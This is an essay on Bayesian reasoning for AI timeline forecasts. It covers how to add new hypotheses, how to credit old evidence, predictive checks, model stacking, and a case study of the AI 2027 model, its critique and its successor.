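Forecasters can use ordinary Bayesian updating to revise the probabilities of the curves on their list after a new measurement. But it has no rule for adding a new curve to the list, because a curve that nobody had described starts with a probability of zero and stays there. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories.

The simplest fix is to take the new trajectory's prior out of the catch-all. In the running example, the forecaster gave fast growth and the plateau 0.4 each, kept 0.2 for the catch-all, and then saw the measure double in six months. A colleague now suggests that capability grows in bursts, each following a new training method, with flat stretches between them. The forecaster moves 0.05 from the catch-all to burst growth. A new method had come into use just before the six months began, so she puts the likelihood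 of a doubling under burst growth at 0.8.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Plateau | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Burst growth | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Remaining catch-all | 0.15 | $x$ | $0.15x$ |

The probability of fast growth is now $0.24/(0.34 + 0.15x)$, which lies between 0.49 and 0.71, compared with 0.48 and 0.80 before the colleague spoke. The upper limit fell because the forecaster now knows of at least one other trajectory that could easily have produced the doubling. If she had published 0.80, assuming that one of her two named hypotheses was true, she would have to lower it to 0.71 even though nothing had happened in AI.

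A newly described trajectory also provides a probability for the milestone, which "something else" can't. Before any evidence, the forecaster's probability for general AI by 2036 was between 0.32 and 0.52. If burst growth gives this milestone a probability of 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.345 and 0.495.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turned this kind of bookkeeping into a method they call open-minded Bayesianism. Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of $10^{-10}$ for a careful kitchen and $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a careless one. If the inspector started with equal priors, she is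 now almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

But five positives out of five are very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so she thinks of a third hypothesis: the test strips are contaminated and always turn positive. Under that hypothesis, the result has a probability of 1. With equal priors for all three, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, even though she hasn't tested another dish. If she had initially thought contamination 1,000 times less likely than a careless kitchen, it would still be about 3 times as probable now.

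The method has two versions. In the vocal version, the catch-all keeps a symbolic prior and likelihood, and a new hypothesis gets its prior retroactively, as burst growth did. In the silent version, the forecaster leaves out the catch-all and reports only probabilities that assume one of the named hypotheses is true. When someone adds a hypothesis, she gives it a posterior $p$ directly and multiplies the other probabilities by $1-p$. Before burst growth was added, she had 0.80 for fast growth and 0.20 for the plateau. If she gives burst growth 0.12, they fall to about 0.70 and 0.18, almost exactly what she got by starting from priors. But in the silent version she has no reason to choose 0.12 rather than 0.5, and Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that old evidence may then have no effect. They recommend using the silent version while the list is unchanged and switching to the vocal version whenever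 somebody adds to it.

The philosopher John Earman worried that each new theory would get a smaller share of the catch-all's probability, until new theories started with almost none. Four new trajectories at 0.05 each would use up the 0.2 that the forecaster gave the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by not giving the catch-all a definite prior, though a humble reasoner may imagine it to be very close to 1. They accept that, as a result, every probability they can put a number on assumes the list of theories is complete.

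### Does an open-minded reasoner find the truth?

If an ordinary Bayesian has the true hypothesis on her list, her predictions will, with probability 1, converge on the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether this still holds when she adds hypotheses over time, including the true one. It does if she eventually stops adding them, because from then on she is an ordinary Bayesian, but it can fail if she never stops.

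Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the true hypothesis is already on the list. People keep proposing new hypotheses under which the next digit is certain to be 0, and a silent reasoner gives each one a posterior of 0.2. Even if she puts the remaining 0.8 on the true hypothesis, her probability for 0 each time is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$ instead of 0.1, and she never stops making this mistake.

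Making new hypotheses share a limited supply of prior probability does not guarantee convergence, because people can tailor a hypothesis to the past. Suppose the digits come from tosses of a fair coin. After 20 tosses, the true hypothesis gives the record a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Somebody then proposes a hypothesis that makes this exact record certain. If its prior is 0.0001 and the prior of the truth is 0.5, the new hypothesis is now about 210 times as probable as the truth, and it can predict anything for the next toss. It will probably fail before long, but as the record grows, the next such hypothesis needs a smaller prior to overtake the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that a stream of these hypotheses, spaced far enough apart, can prevent convergence forever. This problem is the opposite of the one Earman feared, which was that new theories would get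 too little probability.

Their remedy is to stipulate that a new hypothesis predicted the old data exactly as well as the reasoner's own forecasts did, so the old data don't raise or lower its probability, and its posterior when it is introduced equals its prior. They prove that, under this rule and with a limited supply of prior probability, the reasoner's predictions converge on the true probabilities once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis.

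The proof covers only predictions of the next observation, though Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the result extends to longer horizons. A timeline forecaster needs predictions several years ahead. She also needs them soon, and the theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes.

### Should the old ratios stay fixed?

The odds between fast growth and the plateau stayed at 4:1 when burst growth joined the list. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive this behaviour from assumptions about how people choose. They describe each possible state of the world by the consequence that every available action would have. With two research programmes that can each succeed or fail, there are four states; if somebody discovers a third possible outcome, there are nine. Karni and Vierø assume that the discovery doesn't change a person's choices between bets that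 differ only in the original states. If $\pi$ is her probability before the discovery and $\pi^*$ her probability after it, then for any two original states $s$ and $s'$ that she considered possible,

$$\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')} = \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}.$$

Ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Here new possibilities are added and the probabilities of the old ones fall in proportion, which is why the theory is called "reverse Bayesianism". Karni and Vierø acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine the probability of the new possibilities, so how far the old ones fall is up to the person. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended the theory to people who expect to make such discoveries.

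The assumption about bets is plausible in simple cases. A planner may be indifferent between winning $100 if growth is fast and winning $100 if it plateaus. Hearing about burst growth seems to give her no reason to prefer either bet, because she would lose both if growth came in bursts.

But a new possibility can also change how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over another. Suppose the forecaster puts the odds of fast growth against the plateau at 4:1 after the doubling. A colleague then suggests that AI companies may have trained their models on the test's own tasks, which the forecaster had not considered. The forecaster gives this a probability of 0.3 under either hypothesis and thinks it would have made the doubling certain. The likelihood of the doubling is then $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72$ under fast growth and $0.7 \times 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.405$ under the plateau, so the odds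 should fall to about 1.8:1.

Fixed ratios can be defended in this case by applying them only to the priors, which are still equal, but a new possibility can change the priors too. Suppose the forecaster had expected a plateau only if researchers ran out of data or ideas, and she now realizes that governments could cap the size of training runs. A cap is another way a plateau could happen, so she has a reason to raise the plateau's prior above 0.4 and lower the prior for fast growth. Support theory predicts that people will raise their estimates when someone spells out a possibility like this, and here the increase would be justified.

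Fixed ratios can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a forecaster has thought only of fast growth and a plateau, gives each a probability of 0.5, and uses "slowdown" as another word for the plateau. She then realizes that growth could slow without stopping, so a slowdown now includes both a plateau and slower continued growth. If fast growth must stay as probable as a plateau and as probable as a slowdown, then a plateau and a slowdown are still equally probable. That leaves zero probability for slower continued growth, the possibility she has just discovered.

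Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem of this kind for the general version of reverse Bayesianism, which the philosopher Richard Bradley endorses. She argues that no plausible restriction gives the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from Mahtani's cases that people need to work out how a new possibility relates to the old ones before assigning it a probability. In the example, slow growth that continues is a kind of slowdown but not a kind of plateau, so the forecaster can keep the ratio of fast growth to the plateau and let the other ratio change.

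Some philosophers doubt that Bayesians need a new rule. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the catch-all and argues that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to new possibilities. Even so, someone has to decide how much of the catch-all's probability to give each new hypothesis. For timelines, keeping the ratios among the old hypotheses fixed is a reasonable default if the new hypothesis is incompatible with all of them and doesn't offer a new explanation of the evidence for any of them. Burst growth meets both conditions, while a contaminated test fails the second.

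### Credit for data that people had already seen

Burst growth received a likelihood of 0.8 for a doubling that happened before anyone had proposed the hypothesis. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that a strict Bayesian can't count such evidence in a hypothesis's favor. She already knows the evidence $E$, so $P(E) = 1$ and conditioning on $E$ doesn't change her probabilities. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes the philosophers of science Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, who consider this one of the most persistent challenges for Bayesian accounts of evidence.

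Scientists give a new theory credit for explaining facts that were already known. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. When Einstein derived the difference from general relativity in 1915, it counted strongly in the theory's favour, and he had no adjustable number he could have set to force the match.

The two-part hypothesis of Ge and colleagues, in which base models and reasoning each level off, is a harder case. They wrote it in February 2026 for a record ending in November 2025, with four more adjustable parameters than METR's exponential. If the errors for the 15 models are independent and normal, and the forecaster sets the noise separately to suit each curve, the mean squared errors of 204 and 340 mean that the likelihoods differ by a factor of

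$$\left(\frac{340}{204}\right)^{15/2} \approx 46.$$

She could give the two-part hypothesis full credit for this fit but lower its prior because the people who built it had seen the data. With a tenth of the exponential's prior, it would still be favored by 4.6 to 1, and with a fiftieth, it would be slightly less probable than the exponential. No rule determines how much to lower the prior. If she chooses it after seeing how well the curve fits, she also faces the complaint, mentioned by Sterkenburg and de Heide, that she is counting the old evidence twice.

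Statisticians often penalize a hypothesis for its free parameters instead. For each extra parameter, the Akaike information criterion multiplies the likelihood ratio by $e^{-1}$, and the Bayesian information criterion multiplies it by $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of data points.

| Treatment of the old data | Two-part hypothesis : exponential |
|---|---|
| Full credit, equal priors | 46:1 |
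| Full credit, a tenth of the prior | 4.6:1 |
| Akaike penalty, equal priors | 0.8:1 |
| Bayesian information criterion, equal priors | 0.2:1 |
| No credit, equal priors | 1:1 |

These odds are rough. The errors are measured in minutes, so the early models hardly affect them. Ge and colleagues didn't fit their curve to these 15 errors, and both formulas are unreliable with so few data points. Still, the choice of treatment changes the odds by a factor of more than 200.

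Bayes' theorem already penalizes adjustable parameters if the forecaster averages the likelihood over all the values they could have had, instead of using the best ones. The two-part hypothesis has one inflection date for base models and another for reasoning. Suppose each could have fallen anywhere in a ten-year period, and the curve fits the record well only if each falls in one particular year. Then only about 1% of the hypothesis's prior gets the high likelihood, and 46:1 becomes roughly 0.5:1. General relativity had no such freedom, so the same calculation wouldn't penalize it. Averaging is therefore a better guide than a fixed discount for every hypothesis that came after its data, but it doesn't count the curve shapes that researchers tried and dropped before they published.

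Under Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule, the two-part hypothesis starts with no credit in February 2026 and can gain it only from later data. It has gained very little, because METR's last measurement came before the two curves separated. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is a borderline case. The rule would give no credit for it because it was public before the preprint, but Ge and colleagues didn't use it in their fit. A better test might be whether a result influenced the hypothesis, regardless of when it arrived, but outsiders can't check what the researchers had in mind when they chose the shape of their curve.

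Waiting for later data can also take too long. The food inspector's suspicion of the strips would not count until she had run another test, which would take her a few minutes. A forecaster might wait years for data that separate two growth curves, and the milestone could arrive first. If the forecaster instead accounts for the flexibility of the two-part hypothesis, the data she already has support it about as well as the exponential, or somewhat less. Its probability then depends mainly on her prior, which reflects how often she thinks technologies level off in this way.

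### Listing everything in advance

These problems would disappear if every hypothesis were on the list from the start. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every hypothesis a computer could represent, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it solves the problem of how to reason from observations. A hypothesis here is a program that gives probabilities for the next symbol in a series of data. If the shortest version of the program is $K$ bits long, the hypothesis has a prior of $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the prior.

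Rathmanner and Hutter think this follows both Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest. It would also deal with old evidence, because a program's prior depends on its length and not on when somebody thought of it.

The universal prior comes with a strong guarantee. Let $\mu$ be the true hypothesis, with length $K$, and let $M$ be the average of all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Whatever happens, $M$ gives the record at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. For yes-or-no data, if $M_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the probabilities of "yes" at step $t$, it follows that

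$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\big[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K \approx 0.35\,K.$$

The total error is finite even over an endless series of predictions, so they must converge on the true probabilities. But a milestone arrives only once. If the truth takes 100 bits to write down, the total error can reach about 35, enough for completely wrong forecasts in 34 consecutive years.

No program can compute these predictions. Suppose one did. A slightly longer program could run it and always print the symbol to which $M$ had given the lower probability. The longer program's output is one of the hypotheses on the list, so the total error of $M$ in predicting it would have to be finite. But $M$ would give the symbol that appears a probability of at most 1/2 every time, so its squared error would be at least 1/4 at each step and the total would be infinite. Sterkenburg and de Heide cite the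 philosopher Hilary Putnam, among others, for the conclusion that no Bayesian can include every possible truth from the start, even in theory. A forecaster can restrict her list to programs she can run, but then it is incomplete again.

The priors also depend on the programming language, because a curve that needs one command in one language may need a long routine in another. A translator of fixed length can convert programs between any two general-purpose languages, so a curve's shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of the translator. This difference hardly matters with millions of observations, but timeline forecasters have only a dozen or so, so their choice of language can affect their conclusions.

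Suppose the program for an exponential is 20 bits shorter than the one for a sigmoid in one language and 20 bits longer in another. The prior odds then favor the exponential by about a million to one in the first language and the sigmoid by the same margin in the second. On METR's newer suite, the margin of error for Opus 4.5 implied a Bayes factor of only 1.8 between steady growth and an early plateau. Cancelling a 20-bit advantage would take about 24 independent measurements as informative as that one, but METR's January estimate of the trend since 2023 used 11 models.

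## How can a timeline model be tested without a full list of rivals?

Nobody can list every possible trajectory, so a forecaster has to test her models knowing that all of them may be false. In José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 terminology, AI timelines are an *M-open* problem, meaning that the analyst knows the truth is missing from her list of models and can't write it down. A problem is *M-closed* if one of the listed models is true and she doesn't know which. It is *M-complete* if the truth is not on her list and she uses the listed models anyway because they are easier to compute or explain than what she really believes.

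Bayesian updating can't show that every candidate model is wrong. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) explains that in this case the posterior concentrates on whichever candidate is closest to the truth, however far away that is. Let $d_k$ be the average log-likelihood that candidate $k$ loses per observation, compared with the truth. After $n$ observations, the odds of candidate 1 against candidate 2 have changed by a factor of roughly $e^{n(d_2-d_1)}$. If the candidates lose 0.5 and 0.6, then 50 observations multiply the odds in favor of the first by about 150. Losses of 5.0 and 5.1 would change the odds by the same factor, even though both candidates would be much further from the truth.

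### Simulating from the fitted model

A predictive check compares a model with the data instead of with another model. George Box used the predictions a model makes before anyone fits it, while Irwin Guttman and Donald Rubin used those it makes afterwards, as *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) recounts. Suppose a forecaster wants to check the claim that time horizons have doubled at one fixed rate since 2019. She first fits an exponential to the whole record. She then draws a growth rate and a noise level from the posterior, simulates a horizon for every release date, and repeats this thousands of times. For each simulated record she calculates a number $T$ that matters to her forecast, such as the growth rate since 2024. Finally, she counts how often the simulated number exceeds the real one:

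$$P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\big),$$

where $y$ is the real record and $y^{\text{rep}}$ a simulated one.

A rough calculation can replace the simulation here. On METR's newer suite, the doubling time since 2019 was 197 days, or 1.9 doublings a year. Since 2024 it was 89 days, or 4.1 a year. Suppose nine models came out at even intervals over two years, each with independent noise of 0.9 doublings, the larger of the two margins of error for Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rate fitted to them would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 doublings a year. The observed rate of 4.1 is nearly five standard deviations above 1.9, so almost no record simulated at the lower rate would look like the real one.

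The forecaster can reject a single fixed rate without naming a rival, though she hasn't learned what should replace it. She also picked 2024 after seeing the speed-up, which makes the result look rarer than it is. And if one flaw distorts all the older estimates, the noise isn't independent, and the line could steepen without any change in AI.

Gelman (2014) notes that people usually check a model against the same data they used to fit it, so a model can pass because someone adjusted it to do so. Holding back some data, or waiting for more, addresses this problem. He also notes that a researcher doing ordinary hypothesis testing typically dislikes the hypothesis and hopes to reject it, whereas a researcher checking a model likes the model, assumes it is false, and looks for faults in order to improve it.

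### Does a misfit count if nobody has a better model?

Some Bayesians see no use for such tests. Gelman and Shalizi cite a 1995 textbook by Mark Schervish, who held that an analyst willing to consider models outside her list should add them to it and calculate their posterior probabilities. On this view, improbable data alone don't count against a model. Any particular long sequence of fair coin tosses is improbable, but people don't doubt that the coin is fair unless a plausible alternative makes that sequence much more likely.

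Gelman and Shalizi reply that no analyst can list every possible model. Adding "none of the above" to the list could change the posterior a great deal. They also note that physicists around 1900 could see that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

Their other example is Gelman's study with Gary King of the effects of redrawing American electoral districts. Gelman and King began with the usual model, in which redistricting shifts every state's partisan bias by the same amount. When they plotted the data, the line relating bias before and after an election was much steeper in states that had not redrawn their districts. They had no alternative in mind until they saw the plot, which led them to a new model in which the main effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

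A p-value alone would have been less useful because it would not have shown the direction of the model's error. With enough data, any model fails some check, so Gelman and Shalizi recommend looking for errors that would undermine the conclusion the analyst wants to draw. For a timeline forecaster, a bend in the curve therefore matters more than a surprising result from one AI model.

The psychologist John Kruschke accepts that checks let analysts escape their initial list, but wants the process to remain Bayesian. Kruschke (2012) argues that a check should lead to an expanded model, which the analyst then estimates in the usual way. He would have the analyst repeat this until simulated and real data are similar enough for the purpose at hand. This works well in a field with plenty of data, but a timeline forecaster may discover a misfit and not know how to expand her model.

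She can still check whether every hypothesis on her list predicts the data worse than it should if it were true. Suppose she classifies growth in each of ten quarters as slow, normal or fast. The fast-growth hypothesis gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the plateau hypothesis gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. She then observes five slow quarters, five fast ones and no normal ones. The likelihood of this record is $0.1^5 \times 0.6^5$ under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

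Each hypothesis also implies how well it should predict if it is true. Let its score for a quarter be the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If fast growth is true, its expected score over ten quarters is

$$10\,(0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.6\ln 0.6) \approx -9.0.$$

The actual score is $-14.1$. If either fast growth or the plateau were true, a score that low would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

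This partly answers Schervish, because somebody who gave each outcome a probability of 1/3 every quarter would have done better, scoring $-11.0$. If the catch-all has a prior of 0.2 and the same likelihood as that uniform guess, its posterior is about 0.84. The exact figure depends on how the forecaster divided growth into categories, but the example shows that a misfit can be large enough to matter before anyone has thought of burst growth. However, the test will seldom catch a hypothesis that spreads its probability very widely, because its expected score is already poor.

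### Averaging and stacking

Forecasters who can't settle on one model often combine several. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictions by its posterior probability, which is the right method if one of the models is true. If none is, the weights still converge on a single model. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and eight candidates with means 1 through 8. The candidate with mean 3 is wrong, but it gains on its nearest competitor by an average factor of $e^{0.1}$ per observation, so after 100 observations it is typically ahead by about 22,000 to 1.

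Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have predicted best in combination. For each observation $y_i$, the analyst fits every model $M_k$ to the other observations, $y_{-i}$, and records the probability it gives to the one she left out. She then picks the weights $w_k$, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, to maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k).$$

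In Yao and colleagues' example, this method keeps a mixture of candidates, which predicts better than averaging does except with the smallest samples.

The forecaster's ten quarters show the same difference. With equal priors, both methods give fast growth and the plateau a weight of one half each. If the eleventh quarter is fast, averaging raises the weight of fast growth to 0.86, while stacking raises it only to 0.56. Averaging shifts more because it assumes that one hypothesis was true all along.

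Near-duplicate models also affect stacking less than averaging. When Yao and colleagues added a second copy of the candidate with mean 4, averaging doubled the weight on it, while stacking in theory gives the same predictions as before. If a forecaster assigns equal priors to three slightly different exponentials and one plateau, exponential growth becomes three times as probable as a plateau without any evidence.

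But stacking is less well justified in M-open problems than its results suggest. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) finds that, with enough data, stacking approaches the best Bayesian choice in M-complete problems. The proof does not apply to M-open problems, because the convergence it relies on is undefined there. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking in M-open problems mainly because it performed well in simulations and on real data. They also found that it could be unstable in small samples, and that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. By that standard, a three-parameter sigmoid would need data from at least 15 AI models, and METR's January estimate of the trend since 2023 used 11.

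Timelines also pose a difficulty because the forecaster has to extend each curve beyond the data. If she leaves out an AI model from 2023 but keeps those from 2022 and 2024, she tests how well each curve fills a gap. She could use only earlier models to predict each later one, but the resulting weights would still reflect how well each curve predicts a few months ahead, and she wants to know about the 2030s.

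### The AI 2027 model

The best-known timeline model to be tested is the one behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmer, 30 times as fast and in many copies.

The model came in two versions. The first extended METR's time horizon at 80% success from 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months, until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland set that threshold at ten years of work, and another forecaster on the team set it at a month and a half. The second version, which the group preferred, started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. It then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold and added estimates of how long AI would need to close the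 remaining gaps, such as handling larger and messier projects. Both versions also assumed that AI would speed up the research that improves AI.

In 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the code and its documentation. Its main target was the faster-than-exponential curve, to which the forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40%. Each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes $T$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

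$$T + T(1-\alpha) + T(1-\alpha)^2 + \dots = \frac{T}{\alpha}\big(1-(1-\alpha)^n\big).$$

The total never exceeds $T/\alpha$, however large $n$ gets. With $T = 4.5$ months and $\alpha = 0.1$, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Solving for the horizon gives a curve of the same form as the 1960 population hyperbola, with $k = 6.6$ instead of 0.99.

As a result, the starting horizon hardly matters. The next table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold without any speed-up from automated research. The last column starts from a horizon of 15 billionths of a second, which a reader of the critique's early discussion had tried in the code.

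| Shortening per doubling | Horizon infinite after | From 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (exponential) | never | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% | 45 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 28 months | 30 months |

With the rate of shortening set at 10%, an AI 60 billion times less capable by this measure would reach the milestone only eight months later. The rate affects the date far more than this difference in capability does, but the original model fixed it at exactly 10%.

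The critique also applied the model to past years. The equation for automated research implies that progress in 2022 was only about 0.6 times as fast as in 2024, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress just 3 to 30% faster. Once the model's speed-ups were included, the curve with median settings no longer matched past time horizons, and even the "exponential" version grew faster than an exponential. This was effectively a predictive check, since it used a quantity that nobody had fitted the model to, and it did not require a rival model.

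Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several points, paid the critic $500 and promised corrections. They withdrew one argument for faster-than-exponential growth and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent a typical run of the model. But they defended the shape of the curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also thought it reasonable to use judgement where data were missing, because leaving out an important factor is also an assumption.

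Some objections were to the model's parameters and others to its structure. Changing a parameter's value can fix an error in that parameter, but no choice of values can fix an error in the structure.

| Objection | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% shortening has no uncertainty | parameter | Lifland let it vary in his next version |
| The starting horizon has no uncertainty | parameter | matters little on the curve that reaches infinity |
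| The horizon becomes infinite at a date almost independent of its starting value | structure | the authors kept this kind of curve |
| Automated research makes progress in 2022 too slow | structure | the successor uses different equations |
| The published RE-Bench curve does not feed into the simulation | structure | the authors said they had adjusted its dates by judgement |

The RE-Bench dispute shows that a model that fits the data more closely doesn't always predict better. The forecasters had assumed a maximum score of 2.0. When the critic instead estimated the maximum from the data, the curve levelled off at about 0.5, near the best score at the time. He didn't believe this result and offered it as proof that such curves can't be extrapolated. The forecasters replied that human reference solutions already scored 1.0. By the end of 2025, AI had reached 1.13, more than twice the fitted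 maximum.

The rest of the exchange resembled the statisticians' dispute. Lifland and Kokotajlo called their model the least bad one available and asked for a better one. The critic declined to build one and advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Both sides had a point, because the best available model can still be too poor for a particular use. A defensible set of assumptions leading to a superhuman coder in 2027 was enough to argue that it was a serious possibility, but determining whether the probability was 10% or 40% required a model that passed its checks.

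### The successor

In December 2025 the group replaced both versions with a single new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that its median for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than before. With every setting at Lifland's median, the old time-horizon version gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, or September 2028 if growth was exponential. The new model gave December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference as follows:

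| Change | Delay | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | about 1 year | parameters |
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches the milestone | about 2 years | structure |
| Slower growth in one company's computing power and staff | about 1 year | parameters |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | about 1 year | structure |

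About three of the five years came from correcting the model's structure, the part that had failed when the critic ran it backwards. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. It also contained a bug that overstated how much early AI tools helped. The group attributes only 0.6 years to slower growth than it expected in measured horizons at 80% success.

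New data can also move a model's forecast by many years without any change to the model's structure. The AI Futures Project reports that an earlier model by Tom Davidson predicted AGI in 2040 with his original settings. Computing power and algorithms both advanced faster than he had expected, and with the later figures the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The group's lower estimate of early speed-ups then looked too low. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up that was improbably high even at the model's most aggressive settings. This is the same kind of evidence as the score in the ten-quarter example, and it counts against the model only to the extent that the inferred figure is right. The new model's allowance for ideas getting harder to find may still be correct, with the error somewhere else.

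### What a good forecasting record can show

Milestones such as the superhuman coder have not arrived, so people can grade timeline forecasters only on nearer events. For example, Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

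| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
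| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The typical forecast was close on most benchmarks, about half the true figure for revenue, and three times too high for public concern. Part of the revenue error came from using a starting figure that was several months old. But even from Epoch AI's estimate of about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024, the forecast implied only 2.5-fold growth, and revenue grew almost fivefold. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

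People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI's explanation is that forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland disagrees in this way with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

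Near-term results help distinguish two timeline hypotheses only if they are more likely under one than the other. If a benchmark result has a probability of 0.6 under the short-timeline hypothesis and 0.5 under the long-timeline one, the Bayes factor is 1.2 in favor of short timelines. Five such results would give a factor of about 2.5 if they were independent, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, so the real figure would be lower.

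Some parts of a timeline model don't affect its near-term predictions. In *AI 2027*, the two forecasters set different thresholds for a superhuman coder, and the exponential curve reaches them 28 months apart. But two people who used that curve and disagreed only about the threshold would make the same predictions for every benchmark until the horizon reached a month and a half, so successful predictions up to that point couldn't show which of them was right.

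An early success or failure is most useful when it tests a mechanism that the later dates depend on. For example, the date of a superhuman AI researcher depends heavily on how much AI coders speed up research, so measurements of that speed-up are more relevant to it than another benchmark score. In December 2025, Lifland judged that his own median of 2030 for the superhuman coder looked better than the old model's December 2028. But he was comparing the forecasts with his newer model, since nobody knows the true date.

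The AI Futures Project uses a similar standard when it praises some much older forecasts. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has said since 2001 that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that it will arrive in 2029. Their forecasts look better than those of their contemporaries mainly because many forecasters now expect similar dates. They will look less accurate if human-level AI arrives in 2045.

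### Errors that every variant shares

A sensitivity analysis varies a model's settings one at a time, or draws them all at random, to measure how much the answer changes. The *AI 2027* simulations did this for most of their settings. But the assumption that software progress would not get harder was built into the equations, so no combination of settings could have shown how much it mattered. Cotra's six hypotheses had a similar weakness in their rates of algorithmic progress.

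Suppose 20 variants of a model give dates that differ from one another with a standard deviation of two years. Suppose too that an assumption they all share has moved every date in the same direction, by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of three years. The standard deviation of the error in their average date is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{20} + 3^2} \approx 3.03 \text{ years}.$$

With 100 variants it would be 3.01. The forecaster sees only the two-year spread, which understates the real uncertainty, and running more variants barely helps. Stacking doesn't solve this either, because every combination of the variants contains the shared assumption.

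Running a model backwards can expose a shared error, as it did for *AI 2027*, but only if the error affects something people have already observed. Starting from different data can also help. Most recent models, including the December one, depend on METR's time horizons, so a flaw in that measure would affect them all. In December 2025 Kokotajlo called it the best single source of evidence, but said that relying on it so heavily made him nervous. He worried that METR would largely stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and time. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if someone had measured that carefully every six months.

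## How are probabilities given as ranges calculated and updated?

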